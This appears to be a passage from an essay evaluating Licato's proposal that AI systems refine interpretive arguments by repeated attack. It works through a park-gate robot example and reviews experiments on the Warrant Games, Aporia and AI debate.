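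The scooter riders might begin by claiming that charities deserve an exception. A resident objects that a charity could set off fireworks every night. The riders reply that they meant only some charity events, which corrects their wording but doesn't explain why their own event qualifies. They add that the picnic happens once a year and that each scooter is only 0.1 dB over the limit. The resident points out that ten scooters together are far louder than one, so the riders offer to arrive one at a time and switch off their engines once parked. The resident then asks about the other 39 charities, and the riders suggest that the association allow one such event each summer.

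The objections have changed both what the riders say and what they intend to do, so the residents gain even if they lose the argument. But suppose a resident finally objects that an undisturbed summer matters more than any charity's income. The riders can disagree with that objection, but no further revision will remove it.

Revision can also make a claim too modest to settle the case, because more modest claims are usually harder to attack. If the riders claimed only that some exceptions could be reasonable, hardly anyone could object, but the robot would have no basis for deciding whether to open the gate. The procedure must therefore also require that every revised argument still settle the case.

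Some formal systems give a yes-or-no answer instead of a degree. *Defeasible Logic Programming* draws a tree with an argument at its root and the attacks and counterattacks on it as branches. The argument warrants its conclusion if it is undefeated after all of these are considered. This method requires somebody to supply all the rules and facts from which a program can construct attacks. Nobody can do that for "reasonable exceptions", so minimal defeasibility has to be a matter of degree.

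The process has no natural end, so the stopping point can affect the result. If the robot stops just after revising an argument, nobody has attacked the latest version, and if it stops just after an attack, it may reject an argument that one more reply would have saved. A better rule would be to stop after a round in which the attackers find nothing new, and to record when the robot had to stop earlier.

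### Which standards the attacks serve

Minimal defeasibility serves cogency most directly, because an attack on an argument usually challenges a premise, its relevance or its sufficiency. It also serves the part of reasonableness that requires an arguer to answer objections. But unless some attacker speaks for a general audience, it doesn't test whether that audience could accept the argument. For example, if the riders and one resident settle their dispute by agreeing to hold the picnic at six in the morning, neither side has any reason to mention the people who live next to the park.

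The other standards depend even more on who attacks the argument. An argument that contradicts last month's refusal will stand unless someone remembers the refusal, and the group that was refused is not at the gate. The other charities that might apply next summer are not there either. An attacker who cares only about today's noise might never mention those charities, and the robot could end up with an argument that nobody present can defeat but that allows 40 noisy days.

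Licato expects a less defeasible argument to persuade people who are open to argument, since it answers their objections. This is plausible for readers who had those objections, but others have to read replies to points they never thought of. Every round of attacks also makes the argument longer, so the procedure can worsen the conflict between completeness and brevity.

A designer could reduce these gaps by assigning each attacker a standard. One attacker would search the log and the city's laws for conflicts, another would look for later groups that could rely on the same reason, and a third would object on behalf of absent residents. The robot would receive objections on every standard, but it would still have to decide which objections mattered most.

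### Strength as an input

To find the strongest attacks, a system must already be able to tell strong arguments from weak ones. Licato concedes that minimal defeasibility therefore cannot be a general definition of argument strength. He presents it as a high-level strategy for finding good arguments.

This is a reasonable defence of steps 1 to 5. A chess player who cannot define a good position can still improve a plan by looking for the opponent's best reply. But the defence is less helpful at step 6, where the system compares two finished arguments. "Fewest and weakest" combines the number of objections with their strength, and the two can favour different decisions. If one serious objection remains against admitting the scooters and five minor ones remain against refusing them, the definition does not settle which decision is less defeasible. The association would need to decide how many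 minor objections equal a serious one, which brings back the problem of weights.

Formal versions of the procedure also need strengths as an input. *ABDA-NL* (2026) presents a system in which a user plays an argument game against a computer in ordinary language. A player opens by claiming that an argument has to be the case and then defends it against challenges. A rebuttal, which argues for an incompatible conclusion, succeeds only if it is not weaker than what it attacks. The system compares arguments by their weakest links, but someone has to specify how strong each link is.

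An undercutting attack, which denies that a rule applies in the circumstances, always succeeds in this game, regardless of the arguments' relative strength. The objection that a small excess is not an "ethical reason" is an undercut, because it grants that 0.1 dB is trivial but denies that this is a ground for an exception. A system can also check some premises without ranking arguments, for example by confirming with the city whether a ban exists. Minimal defeasibility can therefore remove many bad arguments before anyone has to judge relative strength. It still needs that judgment for the remaining arguments, such as those for charity and for quiet.

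### The Warrant Games

Licato supports his proposal with research on the Warrant Games, which his laboratory developed. In one of these games, WG-A, a player called the advocate writes a general rule, or warrant, that would explain both halves of an argument from analogy, and another player, the critic, attacks it. *WG-A* (Cooper, Fields and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who argues that lying on a résumé is wrong because cheating in an exam is wrong. The warrant might be "if something is dishonest, it is wrong". The critic offers white lies as a counterexample, and the advocate has to revise the warrant or challenge the attack.

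The game could expose the main weakness of the riders' speed-limit analogy in a few moves. The riders' first warrant might be that officials may overlook anything that misses a legal limit by very little. A critic could reply that someone who turns 18 the day after an election misses the voting age by one day and still can't vote. The riders could then narrow the warrant to cases where officials have discretion to ignore small breaches. The critic could answer that this warrant doesn't fit the park, since the robot has discretion only for ethical or emergency reasons.

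Players cannot chat freely or simply declare a point irrelevant. The lecture *Assessing Evidence Relevance by Disallowing Assessment* explains that this rule exists because people judge relevance in biased ways, so players should have to demonstrate the relevance of evidence through the game. The design is sensible, but it may not improve people's reasoning.

Cooper and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 44 online workers played WG-A and 20 others discussed the same analogies in ordinary chat rooms. The two groups then did about equally well on a test of scientific argumentation. When they took the same test again three days later, the players did better than the chat group (*p* = 0.016, one-tailed).

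The result is weaker than it first appears. The analysis covers only 42 of the 64 participants. The researchers write that a further analysis of both tests together confirmed the difference between the groups, but their table gives *p* = 0.099, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also cannot explain why a benefit would appear only after three days.

In the second experiment, 48 people analysed a deliberately flawed analogy after playing or chatting. The groups did not differ significantly on any numerical rating, including the argument's strength. In the chat group, people tended to rate the argument higher if they listed more strengths and lower if they listed more weaknesses. Among the players, only the number of weaknesses was related to the rating. Playing may therefore have taught people to judge an argument by the attacks on it, as Licato recommends, but the researchers say this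 needs further experiments.

Licato cites the WG-A paper as evidence that the games can combat irrelevant arguments, but the paper offers only modest support. Its experiments compared people's test scores and ratings after a game. They did not measure whether the arguments had become harder to defeat by the end, or whether outside judges thought the arguments had improved.

The game did at least keep players on task. Seventy-eight people played, and moderators received seven reports, only one of which concerned an opponent's bad faith. The reported player had skipped turns and urged the other player to do the same to end the game sooner.

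### The skill of the attacker

An argument can survive attack because it is good or because the attacker is weak. Licato recognizes that a system gains little by considering only weak objections. But a robot has to use a particular attacker, and Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that the choice of attacker could determine the outcome of the case.

Aporia, another game from Licato's laboratory, shows that an attacker's success also depends on which side it has to take. In *Of a Different Persuasion*, Fields, Marji and Licato (2022) had 19 online workers play it. Two players see a rule from a professional code, such as one requiring teachers to act professionally, and a borderline scenario, such as a teacher joking with a pupil at break. The first player has two minutes to choose a side and argue for it, and the second then has two minutes to cast doubt on the argument. A third player picks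 the winner and explains the choice.

The first player won 31 of 48 rounds. Fields and colleagues suspect that first players chose the side that was easier to defend. In a later survey, they showed other people some of the arguments in reverse order, and readers still preferred those by the first players. So if the robot lets the riders choose their position and then tests it with a single attack, their success may show little about how well they reasoned. The robot should also argue for refusing them and have someone attack that argument.

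Templates might help a weak attacker. In *Resolving Open-textured Rules with Templated Interpretive Arguments*, Licato, Fields and Marji (2022) ran a version of Aporia in which players could use only arguments that fitted a given set of templates. A template could remind a resident to ask whether a reading makes some words of the rule redundant. But the templates may leave out a useful type of attack.

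The association could also measure an attacker's skill by planting mistakes. Suppose it inserts 10 known flaws into a set of arguments, and the attacker finds eight of them, along with 12 flaws that nobody planted. If the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, the attacker has found about 80% of them, so there are about 15 in total and it has missed about three. This estimate will be too low if the association plants only obvious errors, but it is better than assuming there are no flaws when an attacker finds none.

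### Debate between AI systems

AI models could supply attackers cheaply and in large numbers. If one model plays both advocate and attacker, however, the attacker is likely to miss the same mistakes as the advocate. For instance, if the model wrongly treats scooters as banned in the city, neither side will challenge that error. Using models from different companies may reduce this risk, although models trained on much of the same text may share some errors.

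Linna and Linna doubt that agentic systems, in which AI models plan and carry out a task in steps, can apply deliberately open terms such as "reasonable" and "fair". They argue that such terms do not break down into well-defined factors, and that applying them requires social norms and common sense that nobody has fully written down. The point about factors is a strong objection to a system that gives each agent one factor to assess, but a weaker one to a debate, where a critic can raise any consideration that seems relevant. Still, if neither side knows how the residents feel about summer picnics, they will not learn it by arguing. Linna and Linna base their claim on the nature of these terms and do not report a test of an agentic system.

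A system that debates also has to judge which side did better, and it may be able to win debates without being good at judging them. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) examined the two abilities separately. It had language models debate people under a formal set of rules, measured how much the debates changed people's beliefs, and then tested whether the models could evaluate the debates. The ability to evaluate matters more for minimal defeasibility, because a model that cannot tell whether a reply answers an objection will stop revising too early or keep revising needlessly.

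Using several judges would make the result less dependent on one model's errors, but He and colleagues list extending their method to larger systems with multiple judges as future work. Their judges also gave verdicts on rules and did not attack or revise arguments.

The experiments on AI advocates and Aporia each test part of Licato's procedure. Suttle and Lillis's advocates wrote a single argument for each side, and Aporia ends after one counterargument. Only the Warrant Games include repeated revision, and their players were people discussing analogies. A direct test would have an AI system write an interpretive argument and revise it through several rounds of attack. Lawyers and lay readers would then compare the first and last drafts on all five standards, without knowing which was which. Researchers should repeat the test with weaker and stronger attackers. They should also include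 a version that the system revised for equally long without attacks, because an improvement might come simply from spending more time on the argument.

### Value conflicts and the tie-breaker

Some disagreements would remain even if the attackers were excellent. Suppose every party accepts that the picnic would raise money for a hospital and spoil a quiet afternoon, but they disagree about which matters more. Each side can answer the other's factual claims, but neither can refute the other's priorities. In Sartor's terms, both conclusions are defensible and neither is justified. Licato accepts that this can happen, especially when opposing arguments assume opposite rankings of the same values.

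He proposes choosing the interpretation that the primary stakeholders would find more acceptable. He considers having the robot shut down or choose at random, but he points out that doing nothing is also a decision, because a robot that shuts down with the gate closed has in effect decided against the riders.

The choice of primary stakeholders may decide the outcome in advance, since residents who want quiet will favour refusal, while the wider public may favour the hospital. The robot has a good reason to start with the association's members, because the association made the rule and so has authority over it. If that authority is what matters, the robot should ask which value the association would put first, rather than which argument would please it more.

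The survey by Fields and colleagues points to another risk, that people may judge an argument partly by who makes it. They showed Aporia arguments to 158 people under invented names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and collected 4,112 ratings of persuasiveness. In eight comparisons of the same argument under different names, the only significant difference in persuasiveness was that arguments scored lower under Black men's names than under Black women's. White arguers were rated more persuasive than Black arguers overall, but that comparison did not hold the argument constant, so the arguments themselves may explain some of the gap. The evidence for bias is therefore mixed, but a robot that predicts what people will accept could learn any bias they have, and would apply it in the close cases that the arguments do not settle.

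Stakeholders may also be too divided to break a tie. Fields and colleagues found much less agreement about persuasiveness in scenarios where at least 35% of participants responded emotionally, for example by insulting the arguers or appealing to pity. The finding is exploratory because the researchers reclassified the scenarios after reading the responses, and their original classification showed no such difference. But disputes about values plausibly provoke strong feelings, in which case the tie-breaker would work worst where Licato most needs it.

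Often the robot can ask the association instead of predicting its answer. The scooter group holds its picnic every year, so the association has months to decide whether charity or quiet should come first. The robot needs to predict only when the scooters are already at the gate and nobody from the association answers the phone. It should then record that the arguments were tied and that it guessed, so that nobody later treats the guess as a precedent about the value of charity.
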